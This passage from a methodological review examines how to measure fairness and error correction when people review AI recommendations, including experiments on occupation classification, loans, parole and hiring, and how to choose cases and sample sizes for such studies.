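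Each comparison revealed a different disparity. Without the tool, workers investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even at the same level of risk. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. But following the score alone would probably have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families than workers carried out with the tool. The trial would have missed this second disparity if it had compared workers with the tool only to workers without it.

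### Shifted errors and corrected errors

A gap between groups can shrink because reviewers catch the AI's mistakes or because they make new ones. Suppose two teams of reviewers handle the 400 applications from the start of this section, and both follow all the AI's advice about group A. In group B, the AI rejected 120 people, 30 wrongly and 90 correctly. The first team thinks the AI is unfair to group B and reverses a fifth of these rejections, but can't tell which are wrong, so it reverses 6 wrong rejections and 18 correct ones. The second team reverses 6 wrong rejections and no correct ones.

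| | All advice followed | A fifth of B's rejections reversed | Six wrong rejections reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rejections, A and B | 10 and 30 | 10 and 24 | 10 and 24 |
| False acceptances, A and B | 30 and 10 | 30 and 28 | 30 and 10 |
| **False-rejection gap** | +20 | +14 | +14 |
| **False-acceptance gap** | −20 | −2 | −20 |
| **Selection-rate gap** | −20 | −8 | −17 |
| Corrective overrides in B | 0 | 6 | 6 |
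| Detrimental overrides in B | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| **Errors in B** | 40 | 52 | 34 |

The first team made 12 more errors about group B than the AI did, while the second team made 6 fewer. Yet the first team did better if judged only by the gaps in error rates, because it matched the second team on false rejections and nearly eliminated the other gap. Schoeffer and colleagues draw this distinction in their experiment on occupations, where the gap narrowed because the types of errors shifted, not because participants got better at detecting wrong advice.

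Whether the first team's result is worse depends on how much harm mistaken acceptances do. Both teams helped the same number of qualified people in B, but the first also accepted 18 more unqualified people, which made its treatment of B nearly as lenient as its treatment of A. If a mistaken acceptance only wastes an interview, an employer might prefer this result. If it gives someone a loan they can't repay, the 18 people may be worse off. The gaps don't measure these harms, so they can't show which result is better.

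Someone who knows only each applicant's group and the original recommendation can even remove both error-rate gaps. Hardt and colleagues describe rules that do this by reversing some recommendations at random. In this example, reversing one in six acceptances in A and one in six rejections in B brings every error rate to 25%. Equalised odds then holds exactly, but errors rise from 40 to 50 in each group, and no rule of this kind could equalise the rates with fewer errors. A gap of zero is therefore no evidence that reviewers judged anyone more carefully.

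Gaps can also close because decisions get worse for the better-treated group. If reviewers rejected another 20 qualified people from group A, the false-rejection gap would fall to zero, but no one in group B would be better off.

A study should therefore report each gap alongside both groups' error rates and the number of corrective and detrimental overrides in each group.

### Differences in override rates

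Some studies compare how often people override the AI for each group:

override-rate gap = P(override | B) − P(override | A)

A gap in override rates between the groups may only reflect where the AI makes its mistakes, even if it looks like prejudice. A perfect reviewer would reverse only the AI's wrong rejections, which are 10 of 80 in A (12.5%) and 30 of 120 in B (25%). A reviewer who makes mistakes but treats the groups alike would show a gap too. If they reverse half of the wrong rejections and a tenth of the correct ones in each group, they override 15% of rejections in A and 20% in B.

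Groups can also receive unequal treatment when their rates are equal. A reviewer might reverse 15% of the rejections in each group, but correct all 10 wrong rejections in group A and none of the 30 wrong rejections in group B.

The same problem affects studies of real decisions. According to *Man and machine*, Stevenson and Doleac found in 2024 that race helped predict when judges departed from algorithmic sentencing advice. The review suggests that bias may explain this, partly because being black was associated with longer sentences. That is plausible, but to establish it, researchers would also need to know how often the advice was wrong for each group.

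Calculating separate override rates for wrong and correct recommendations removes much of the ambiguity. Researchers should also split these rates by whether the AI recommended accepting or rejecting the person. In the occupation experiment, participants overrode more advice about women than about men, but the AI mostly labelled women as teachers, and participants were more willing to override that label for either sex.

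A stronger design shows different participants the same file with the same recommendation and changes only the group of the person described. The parole experiment used part of this approach by copying each criminal history across all four combinations of sex and race, so the groups had the same records and the same rate of re-offending. If participants override the same recommendation on the same record more often for one group, the AI's errors cannot explain the difference.

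### Few cases and exaggerated gaps

Measuring gaps in error rates takes more data than measuring overall accuracy, because each error rate is calculated from only some of the cases. If a participant judges 16 applicants, split evenly by qualification and between two groups, only four are qualified members of each group. One extra false rejection in a group raises the participant's false rejection rate for that group by 25 percentage points.

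Such noise is especially misleading when researchers average the absolute gaps of individual participants, because chance differences in opposite directions no longer cancel out. Even unbiased participants then appear to have a gap.

This problem affects the parole experiment's main result. Its 48 participants judged 8 cases alone, 16 with the AI's recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and a chart of the model's supposed bias. Their accuracy was about 60% in all three stages. The second row of the table shows the average absolute gap that chance alone would produce if every participant were right 60% of the time for both sexes.

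| | Alone (8 cases) | With AI (16 cases) | With AI and chart (32 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy gap between the sexes | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Expected from chance alone | about 27 points | about 19 points | about 14 points |

The researchers attribute the fall to fairer decisions, but the larger number of cases could explain all of it. They report that a simulation before the study showed no significant effect of the unequal numbers, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

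Absolute gaps can reveal bias that the average signed gap hides. If half the participants favour men by 10 points and the other half favour women by 10 points, the average signed gap is zero even though everyone is biased. A better solution is to give every condition the same number of cases and report both the average signed gap and how much participants' signed gaps vary beyond what chance would produce.

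Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that a similar exaggeration affects common summaries of differences between many groups, and propose a correction for the variance:

true variance between groups ≈ observed variance − average sampling variance

In one of their simulations, a model is right 80% of the time for each of 100 groups, with 50 people in each. The true variance between groups is zero, but chance alone gives the observed accuracies a standard deviation of about 6 points. The usual way of estimating uncertainty, *bootstrapping*, draws repeated samples from the observed data, which adds a second source of noise. In 1,000 runs of this simulation, the ordinary 95% bootstrap interval never included the true value. With an estimator that subtracts both sources of noise, the intervals included it at least 93% of the time in all four scenarios the researchers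 tried.

With only two groups, the simplest protection is to pool the decisions, calculate one signed gap for each condition and report its confidence interval. The interval also guards against the opposite mistake of treating a non-significant gap as proof of equality. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) uses an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. Across 155 cases, differences in accuracy between demographic groups were all significantly smaller than two percentage points. This is much stronger evidence of equal accuracy than a failure to find a difference, but equal accuracy does not imply equal treatment. The AI in the applicant example would pass the same test despite error-rate gaps of 20 points, so researchers should test each error rate separately.

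### Overlapping and uncertain groups

A study can find no gap by sex and no gap by race but still miss a group that fares badly. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 10% of qualified Black men and white women, and 30% of qualified white men and Black women. With equal numbers of qualified applicants in each group, the rate is 20% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants. The gap appears only when the study compares all four combinations of sex and race.

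Checking combinations of attributes, such as race and gender, quickly leads to very small groups. In a standard dataset of 48,842 people, Lum and colleagues found some race and gender combinations with fewer than 50 members. Leaving such groups out would hide the people most likely to be overlooked, but reporting their raw gaps would exaggerate the differences. Researchers can choose a few important combinations in advance, recruit enough cases for them and show the uncertainty. Grimon and Mills are cautious about their results for Black children, who made up only 4% of the sample.

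Many studies leave participants to infer the group membership of the person they are deciding about from a name, a photograph or a pronoun, and some participants will guess wrong or not notice. Researchers can ask at the end what participants assumed, but the main analysis should still use the group that the researchers assigned, because participants' guesses may depend on the decision they made.

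Errors in the researchers' own labels also distort the gap. If a fifth of the labels in each group of the applicant example were swapped at random, the measured false-rejection rates would be 14% and 26%, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 12. When mislabelling depends on the case, the measured gap can be too large or too small. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows how to estimate a plausible range for this distortion when researchers have only a probability that each person belongs to a group.

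### When the record of correct answers is biased

Every error-rate gap depends on the ground truth, which may be less reliable for one group, as with re-arrest records where police watch some neighbourhoods more closely. Suppose the employer's records wrongly list 20 of the 100 qualified people in B as unqualified. A reviewer who correctly accepts all 100 would appear to have wrongly accepted 20 of the 120 people listed as unqualified, or 17%, compared with none in A. A reviewer who reproduced the faulty records would seem perfectly fair while rejecting a fifth of B's qualified applicants. Better statistics can't fix this, because the error is in the ground truth itself.

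An outcome that the decision-makers do not control can help measure the fairness of their decisions. The algorithm in the child protection trial predicted placement in foster care, which depends partly on the agency's own judgement. Grimon and Mills instead evaluated the decisions with hospital records of injuries and other conditions associated with maltreatment. Injury-related admissions were 21% lower among children whose cases the teams could assess with the tool. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income were about half as large as in the control group, but these reductions were not statistically significant. Hospital records miss injured children who never reach a hospital, but they do not simply repeat the agency's earlier decisions.

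## What have experiments found about explanations and fair decisions?

In 2019, Dodge and colleagues wrote that explanations let people "identify and address fairness and other issues" in AI systems. Their experiment measured only how fair people judged a model to be, not whether they could correct unfairness. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, participants noticed unequal treatment more easily when the explanation described similar cases. When it described how features influenced the decision, participants felt more confident that they understood the model and rated it as fairer.

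Later experiments also recorded what people decided. Explanations made some kinds of unfairness easier to notice, but there is little evidence that people then corrected more of the AI's mistakes.

### One set of recommendations, two sets of highlighted words

The occupation experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues is the most informative of these studies because it measured perceptions, overrides and error rates together. The researchers recruited 600 people online to read 14 biographies and paid them 5 pence each time they correctly identified a professor or a teacher. A third saw no explanation, a third saw job-related words highlighted and a third saw gendered words highlighted.

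To vary the highlights without varying the advice, the researchers trained two models. One could use only 543 words that are more common in the biographies of professors or teachers than in those of any other occupation, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other could use only the 214 words that best predict a person's gender, including "husband" and "wife" but also "engineering" and "dance". The researchers then picked biographies for which both models gave the same answer with similar confidence, so each set of highlights described a real model.

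The 14 biographies covered six types of case:

| Person | True occupation | AI's recommendation | AI correct? | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Teacher | Teacher | Yes | 3 |
| Woman | Professor | Teacher | No | 3 |
| Woman | Professor | Professor | Yes | 1 |
| Man | Teacher | Teacher | Yes | 1 |
| Man | Teacher | Professor | No | 3 |
| Man | Professor | Professor | Yes | 3 |

All six errors follow the stereotype that professors are men and teachers are women. The researchers chose them because real software tends to make such errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that occupation classifiers more often fail to recognise women in male-dominated jobs, even when the software ignores pronouns. The researchers included the woman whom the AI correctly called a professor and the man whom it correctly called a teacher to keep participants from concluding that the AI labels every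 woman a teacher and every man a professor. Both appeared among the first five cases, partly so that participants would not see too many errors early on and lose confidence in the AI.

On these cases, the AI mistook three of the four women professors for teachers, but none of the three men professors. It also mistook three of the four men teachers for professors, but none of the three women teachers. The error rates for men and women therefore differed by 75 percentage points in both occupations.

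### Fewer unequal errors without fewer errors

| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Professors mistaken for teachers: women's rate minus men's | 19.3 points | Larger | 9.7 points |
| Teachers mistaken for professors: men's rate minus women's | 19.0 points | Larger | Smaller |
| Perceived fairness (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |

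Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.260). Participants who saw no explanations already had much smaller gender gaps than the AI. They mistook 41.3% of women professors and 21.9% of men professors for teachers.

The overrides show how the gaps changed. The table compares each explanation group with the group that saw no explanation.

| | Job-related words | Gendered words |
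|---|---|---|
| Corrective overrides, women's biographies | No change (p = 0.834) | Slightly more (p = 0.083) |
| Corrective overrides, men's biographies | Fewer (p = 0.011) | No clear change (p = 0.588) |
| Detrimental overrides, women's biographies | More (p = 0.013) | Slightly more (p = 0.110) |
| Detrimental overrides, men's biographies | Slightly fewer | Slightly more (p = 0.078) |

Participants who saw gendered highlights overrode more of the AI's stereotyped labels, whether those labels were right or wrong, so they called more women professors and more men teachers. The ratio of corrective to detrimental overrides did not improve in either explanation group. As the researchers stress, the smaller gap therefore came from shifting errors between women and men.

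Participants who saw job-related highlights mistook more teachers of both sexes for professors. The increase was larger for men, so the gap between the sexes widened, which the paper describes as reinforcing stereotypes. That is only part of the effect, because participants also seem to have become more willing to call anyone a professor. Highlighted words such as "research" and "phd" may have made an academic career look more likely for both men and women.

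Several of the p-values for gendered highlights are between 0.05 and 0.12, so the evidence for any one of these shifts is weak. There is stronger evidence that the two kinds of highlight led to different overall rates of overriding (p = 0.005).

### Perceived fairness and the number of overrides

After the task, participants in the two explanation groups rated how much they agreed that the AI's procedures were free of bias, that its procedures upheld ethical and moral standards, and that it was fair for the AI to consider the highlighted words.

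Participants who gave the AI the lowest rating had overridden 52% of its recommendations on average, compared with 31% for those who gave it the highest. Corrective and detrimental overrides both rose as ratings fell, and the ratio between them stayed roughly constant, so participants who gave lower ratings were no better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones.

These figures are consistent with the idea that explanations affect overriding by changing perceived fairness. The override rate fell by 21 percentage points from the lowest fairness rating to the highest, or about 5 points for each of the four steps. The two explanation groups differed by one step in perceived fairness, and their override rates were about 43% and 39%, calculated from their adherence to correct and wrong advice. If the ratings caused the overriding, the one-step difference could account for the whole difference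 in override rates.

But the experiment can't show that they did, because the researchers randomly assigned the highlights, not the perceptions. Participants also gave their ratings after the task, so someone who had just rejected half of the AI's recommendations may have rated it harshly because of that. The researchers waited because asking beforehand might have prompted participants to look for bias.

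The fairness ratings also poorly reflected the AI's actual errors. Participants rated the model that used only job-related words one point fairer than the model that used gendered words, although both made the same mistakes on these 14 biographies, with the same 75-point gaps.

### What the choice of cases built into the result

Because every error by the AI followed the stereotype, overriding more recommendations would have narrowed the gap even if participants had chosen which ones at random. Suppose a participant overrides a share *v* of all recommendations without regard to the person or the biography. The participant will then misjudge a share [3(1 − *v*) + *v*] ÷ 4 of the women professors, since the AI was wrong about three of the four, and a share *v* of the men professors. The difference is

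gap = 75 − 150*v* percentage points

The gap would be 15 points at an override rate of 40%, roughly that of the group without explanations, and 10.5 points at 43%, roughly that of the group with gendered highlights. So about half of the reported fall from 19.3 to 9.7 points could have come from participants overriding the AI slightly more often, without paying particular attention to gender. A clearer test would also have included errors in the opposite direction, with women teachers whom the AI called professors and men professors whom it called teachers. These cases would have shown whether participants resisted stereotypes or the AI in general.

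The AI was also right about only 8 of the 14 biographies, or 57%. Its two underlying models did considerably better on ordinary biographies, but the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases to get enough errors to study. At 57% accuracy, overriding another 3% of recommendations at random lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points. If the AI were right 85% of the time, it would lower accuracy by 2.1 points. Shifting errors therefore has almost no effect on accuracy in this experiment, but it might have a larger one in a real recruitment system. The experiment is still a fair test of discernment, because participants could gain little just by following the AI more often.

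The participants were lay people who were paid a few pence to judge strangers. A recruiter who reads academic biographies every day might spot the wrong recommendations, with or without highlights. Recruiters might also respond differently to gendered words if they worried about breaking employment law. Each participant saw only one kind of highlight, while a real model's explanations might highlight gendered words for one candidate and qualifications for the next. The results show how such explanations can affect decisions, but the size of the effect may be quite different in other settings.

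### Bias that works through another feature

In the occupation experiment, anyone could recognise "wife" as a gendered word. Bias is harder to see when a model uses a *proxy*, an apparently neutral feature associated with group membership. In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, some participants saw each applicant's gender, a protected feature, while others saw the applicant's university, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

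The researchers analysed data from 350 people recruited online. The AI recommended approving two of every five women and three of every five men. In the explanation groups, a bar chart showed how far each feature pushed the AI towards predicting that the applicant would repay on time or late. After ten decisions, everyone read the notice about the AI's bias, and some of those who saw universities also learned which ones were associated with women. The main fairness measure was the approval rate for women divided by the rate for men, so a value of 1 means equal rates. The AI's recommendations alone gave a value of 0.67.

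| Comparison | Gender shown | University shown |
|---|---|---|
| Chart, compared with no chart (before the notice) | More people saw the AI as unfair, but approval rates became less equal | No change in perceived fairness, and approval rates became less equal |
| Notice about bias, without a chart | No significant change | No significant change |
| Notice plus the link between universities and gender, without a chart | Not tested | More people saw the AI as unfair, but approval rates did not change significantly |
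| Notice, with a chart | Women's approval rate rose, but the ratio did not change significantly | Approval rates became more equal |

The chart lowered women's approval rate and left men's about the same. Participants' comments suggest one reason is that a chart can make a biased judgement look reasonable. Without the chart, participants used their own opinions of the universities, and one dismissed Kenyon College because they had never heard of it. With the chart, some wrote that an applicant from a women's college had not gone to a good college, which matched the AI's assessment.

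Participants with a chart approved more women once they knew about the bias, but they did not do detectably better than people who had received neither the chart nor the notice. This suggests that the notice mainly undid the harm the chart had caused.

Here too, participants seem to have made more errors of one kind and fewer of another. When they saw gender, the chart made them refuse more people who would have repaid and approve fewer who would not have. The notice reversed both changes, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. When participants saw universities, the full notice made approval rates more equal but lowered accuracy by about 1%.

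However, the data make "accuracy" difficult to interpret. The loans came from real records that didn't include the borrower's gender, so the researchers invented one for each borrower. To imitate records shaped by past discrimination, they assigned genders so that 40% of women and 60% of men repaid on time. As a result, a perfect forecast would approve women at 0.67 times the rate for men, exactly as the AI did. Someone who evens out the approval rates therefore tends to score lower on accuracy than someone who follows the AI's bias.

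The chart made decisions less fair by the standard of demographic parity. Error-rate gaps might give a different answer, because a flawless forecast has no such gaps. The main results give error rates only for everyone together, so they don't show whether the explanations made people misjudge creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men.

A smaller complication is that the researchers measured reliance from answers on a five-point scale and counted a neutral answer as agreement with the AI. Some participants wrote that they recognised the bias against an applicant and then chose the neutral option, so the researchers counted them as having followed a recommendation they doubted.

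### Bias that remains after the AI is gone

Goyal and colleagues compare their result with an experiment by Wang and colleagues on bidding for rental housing, which varied how biased the AI was and whether it explained its predictions. Explanations made participants' decisions less fair in that experiment too. The effect continued after participants stopped seeing the AI's predictions and explanations, which suggests that they had learned the bias as if it were a fact about the housing market. This finding is about unequal treatment and does not show that people became better or worse at catching wrong predictions.

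A lasting effect like this would also be a problem for within-subjects designs. If participants decide with a biased AI first and alone afterwards, their "unaided" decisions may already contain the AI's bias. Counterbalancing spreads this problem evenly over the conditions but does not remove it. The decisions participants make before seeing any advice are the safest baseline.

People can also create a disparity by responding differently to the same advice for different groups. Green and Chen found this in 2019 with risk scores for criminal defendants. Seeing the scores led participants to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. Suppose a tool wrongly labels 20 of every 100 harmless defendants in each group as dangerous. If judges accept 90% of these warnings about one group and 70% about the other, they will wrongly detain 18 of every 100 harmless defendants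 in the first group and 14 in the second. An audit of the tool alone would not detect this 4-point gap, because the tool's error rate is the same for both groups.

### Professionals who knew that the AI discriminated

Most of these participants were lay people. The largest experiment with professionals is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, as the European Union's AI Act expects it to. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

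The applicants were real people too. In an earlier stage, 528 members of the public added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also played a game in which they received a loan, saw it triple in value and decided how much to pay back. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done at the sums or how much the applicant had repaid.

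A third of the professionals decided alone, a third had help from a "generic" AI, and a third had help from a "fair" AI. The generic AI used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The fair AI left out gender and nationality. Both AIs showed a grade for each characteristic as well as an overall grade. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate and that relying on the fair one would not.

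Fairness here meant that an applicant's gender or nationality did not affect the chance of selection once the other characteristics were equal.

| | Effect of gender on selection | Effect of nationality on selection |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when the overall grades differed by two steps, they chose the favoured applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. But small influences on individual choices reversed the average preference between women and men.

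The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, by about the same amount in all three groups. Before the task, they had said which kinds of applicant they favoured, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. The researchers had feared that even a fair AI might help people discriminate more precisely by giving them a neutral starting point to adjust, but they found no sign of this.

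EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The results for the generic AI reasonably support that conclusion. The claim that people follow both AIs equally is less well supported, because the study found no difference between them but could have missed a modest one.

The professionals also earned no more with an AI than without one, although most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. So the fair AI made their choices more equal between women and men, but not noticeably better. Comparing the chosen applicant's performance with the rejected applicant's, separately for women and men, would show whose abilities the professionals misjudged.

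Both AI groups saw the explanations, so the experiment can't isolate their effect. Adding an AI group that saw only the overall grade would have isolated it. Leaving gender and nationality out of a model does not guarantee that it is fair. Income or education could act as a proxy for either, and the experiment on women's colleges shows how easily this can happen.

Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer, and when the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. An explanation that exposes bias could fail to help a company simply because its staff do not think they are allowed to act on it. Experiments with online volunteers would not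 reveal this problem, because the volunteers are not making decisions on behalf of an employer.

### Showing people a chart of the bias itself

The explanations in these experiments described individual recommendations, and people had to infer from them that the AI was biased. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* tested showing people the bias more directly in its parole experiment. Participants saw a chart beside each recommendation, with a line showing the AI's overall bias towards one ethnic group and bars showing how much each feature contributed to it. A short video explained how to read the chart.

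The reported gaps between groups shrank, but as the previous section explained, they would have shrunk anyway because participants judged more cases in each later condition. The chart concerned only ethnic bias, and nothing suggested to participants that the AI might treat women and men differently. Yet the accuracy gap between the sexes fell from 24.5 to 11.0 points, nearly as much as the gap between Black and white candidates, which fell from 26.6 to 11.1. If the chart had narrowed the gaps, its effect should have been clearer for ethnicity, whereas judging more cases would narrow both gaps by similar amounts.

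The paper also reports that the chart helped people deny parole more accurately. The share of denials that were correct rose from 45% when participants decided alone to 53% with the AI and 63% with the chart. These averages are hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. Half of the candidates re-offended, and participants were right about 60% of the time in every condition. Correct denials must therefore outnumber wrong ones across all decisions, so the share should exceed 50% even without help. One possible cause is that the analysis counted the share as zero whenever a participant denied nobody in a group of candidates, which would happen most often in the condition with the fewest cases.

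The design also gave participants no real bias to correct. The researchers simulated the advice so that it was right for half of the candidates in every group, and they generated the bias shown in the charts at random. A participant who read "high bias" beside a recommendation therefore had no better reason to reject it than one who read "low bias". This kept the materials balanced and let the researchers test whether a warning about bias changes behaviour. Agreement with the AI fell from 58.9% to 56.6% when the chart appeared, which was not a significant change. Testing whether such charts help people correct a biased AI would require an AI whose errors fall more heavily on one group.

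Participants also often misunderstood the bias, correctly identifying its amount 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They rated the system with the chart as less usable (65 out of 100) than the AI's recommendations alone (73).

### Why knowing about bias may not reveal the errors

A reviewer who knows an AI is biased against a group, but can't tell which of its recommendations are wrong, will mostly shift errors rather than reduce them, as in the previous section's hiring example.

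A chart of features lets reviewers be more selective, because they can ignore the bar for gender and check whether the remaining bars still favour refusal. Some participants in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues tried this. One upheld a prediction of late payment for a woman because the other features still pointed to it. Others counted the biased feature along with the rest. One accepted a prediction of late payment for a woman, and another changed a prediction from on time to late for an applicant from a women's college, although the remaining features favoured approval in both cases. No group received instructions to ignore the biased feature, so whether people could do this reliably remains untested.

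Even perfect subtraction would remove only the influence of the feature people can see. In the occupation experiment, the model with job-related words had no access to gendered words, yet it still misclassified three of the four women professors as teachers. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that explanations need to do more than reveal whether a model uses sensitive information, and suggest telling decision-makers how the AI performs for each group. Such figures would describe the errors, but only as averages. A reviewer would still need something in the individual application to show her when the AI was wrong.

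## Which cases, participants and sample size does the study need?

If an AI is right 90% of the time, a participant who judges 20 cases will see about two wrong recommendations. Two are too few to show whether an explanation helps people catch mistakes, so researchers often select extra cases that the AI gets wrong. But the extra errors can change how people treat the advice.

### How the mix of cases changes behaviour

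*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) confirmed that people use an AI less after seeing it make more mistakes. According to the review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found that people who had watched an automated aid make errors distrusted even reliable aids, unless someone explained why the errors occurred. The effect of an explanation may therefore depend on how many errors participants see.

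How often each true answer occurs also matters. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares how radiologists judged the same 758 mammograms in routine screening, where cancer is rare, and in a study where half the cases had cancer.

| | Cases flagged | Cancers flagged | Healthy cases correctly left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening, no AI | 34% | 64% | 96% |
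| Study, no AI | 59% | 84% | 67% |
| Study, with AI | 46% | 78% | 85% |

The AI seems to have greatly reduced false alarms in the study. But radiologists in routine screening had raised even fewer without AI, so the study itself may have made radiologists readier to flag cases, and much of the AI's benefit may have come from reversing that. The settings differed in other ways, such as the consequences of a mistake, but other research also suggests that the frequency of cancer matters. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers slipped cancer cases into a radiology practice's normal work, bringing the share with cancer to about 1%. Radiologists missed more cancers there than in a laboratory set where cancer was common.

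Lai and colleagues note that people may rely more on an AI when the task is hard for them, so results from such tasks may not hold where people outperform the AI. *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* tested doctors on 130 scans from the hardest quarter of stroke cases, but kept the AI's performance at its level for all cases. Advice probably helps more on such a sample than on ordinary scans, because only the doctors perform worse than usual.

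It is less clear whether people react more strongly to an AI's errors on easy tasks than to its errors on hard ones. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI lower when it missed people who were easy to see. In the experiment on generative AI, however, errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The difficulty of the tasks an AI fails may affect people's ratings of it more than their use of it.

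The order of cases can also matter. Rong and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants who saw the system's weaknesses first used its explanations less than those who saw its strengths first. Researchers should randomise the order for each participant, or at least use several orders. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, used ten different sequences of 30 cases for each task.

Two AIs with the same overall accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants had more trouble judging when to follow the AI's advice when it was trained on data with too many dengue cases than when it was trained on balanced data.

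A fairness study needs AI errors in both directions for every group. With two groups, two true answers and two possible recommendations, there are eight kinds of case. The occupation experiment left out two of them because all its errors followed the stereotype. Each kind also needs several cases. If a study includes only one woman whom the AI correctly calls a professor, nobody can tell whether participants responded to her gender or to something else in her biography. According to *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999), this problem threatens whether a study measures what it claims to measure, as well as whether its results generalise.

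### Representative samples and samples with extra errors

A random sample of the cases people will face gives a direct estimate of how well they will decide, though those cases may not be typical of everything the AI processes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analysed 122 questions that a system had passed to people because the AI's confidence was low. The AI was wrong on 76 of them, but the sample was representative of the work left to people.

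When errors are rare, researchers can include more of them and then *reweight* the results, which means giving each kind of case the weight it would have in use. For example, if half the recommendations in a study are wrong, compared with 10% in use, the cases with wrong recommendations would get 10% of the total weight.

| | Recommendation alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed | 80% | 76% |
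| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40% | 52% |
| Accuracy in the study (half wrong) | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy in use (10% wrong) | 76% | 73.6% |

With explanations, accuracy in use would be 0.9 × 76% + 0.1 × 52% = 73.6%. The explanation raises accuracy by 4 points in the study but would lower it by 2.4 points in use, because the extra correct recommendations people reject would outnumber the extra mistakes they catch. At these rates, the explanation helps only if more than a quarter of the recommendations are wrong.

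For a fairness study, researchers need a separate weight for each of the eight kinds of case. They also need to draw cases at random within each kind, because picking the most striking errors would distort the result even after reweighting. Reweighting also can't correct for a kind of case that the study left out.

Reweighting assumes that people would follow the same shares of correct and wrong recommendations if errors were rarer. The screening results give reason to doubt this. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports results weighted to the normal frequency of cancer, but advises readers to treat its findings about behaviour as differences between conditions, not as rates to expect in practice. Even those differences could change if an explanation works better when errors are common. Researchers can check for such changes by giving some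 participants a sequence of cases with a realistic error rate.

### Keeping a cue as informative as it would be in use

Suppose a study tests whether people make good use of an AI's confidence. In a large set of past cases, the AI shows high confidence for 80% of its correct recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones. If the study uses 20 correct and 10 wrong recommendations, it should show high confidence for 16 of the correct ones and 4 of the wrong ones.

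If the ten wrong recommendations the researchers picked all happened to have low confidence, participants could catch every mistake by rejecting low-confidence recommendations, even though this rule would miss 40% of mistakes in use. Features nobody meant to test can cause the same problem. If wrong recommendations have shorter explanations by chance, participants who distrust short explanations will seem good at spotting mistakes.

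Removing the connection between the cue and correctness causes the opposite problem. If high confidence accompanied 80% of correct recommendations and 80% of wrong ones, anyone who sensibly relied on confidence would appear to be making a mistake. The used-car experiment had this limitation because its balanced cases made agreement between photographs and specifications uninformative. Such a design shows whether people respond to a cue, but not whether responding to it would lead to worse decisions at work.

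Researchers can also vary how informative a cue is. *Adjust for Trust* included one AI whose confidence matched how often it was right and another that was overconfident. Their accuracy also differed (71% and 64%), so comparing them would not isolate the effect of confidence.

Adding errors changes what a cue means even if the proportions are right. In the example, high-confidence recommendations are right 80% of the time in the study (16 of 20), but if the AI is right in 90% of cases in actual use, they are right about 95% of the time there. If the instructions give an accuracy figure, it should be the one for the study.

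### Lay people and professionals

Online volunteers are cheap and plentiful, so they are useful for testing whether an explanation can work as its designers expect. Their results can support a claim about loan officers or judges only if those professionals would respond similarly. Lai and colleagues found that many studies used tasks that require expertise but seldom recruited experts.

The few direct comparisons suggest that participants' experience can change the result. Rong and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations improved novices' performance but worsened experts'. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, AI assistance raised the share of aneurysms that inexperienced readers found from 69% to 100%. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, though not statistically significantly.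 Very experienced readers had little room to improve because they already found 94% without the AI; with it, they found 97%.

Professional samples are often too small to show how expertise matters. Rong and colleagues cite a review of 73 sources on expertise, most of which included only five to ten experts. In *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification*, three spine surgeons each assessed 50 cases. With AI assistance, the senior surgeon's accuracy rose from 86% to 88%, and the two junior surgeons' rose from 78% to 88% and from 72% to 86%. With only one senior surgeon, the study can't separate the effect of seniority from that surgeon's own habits.

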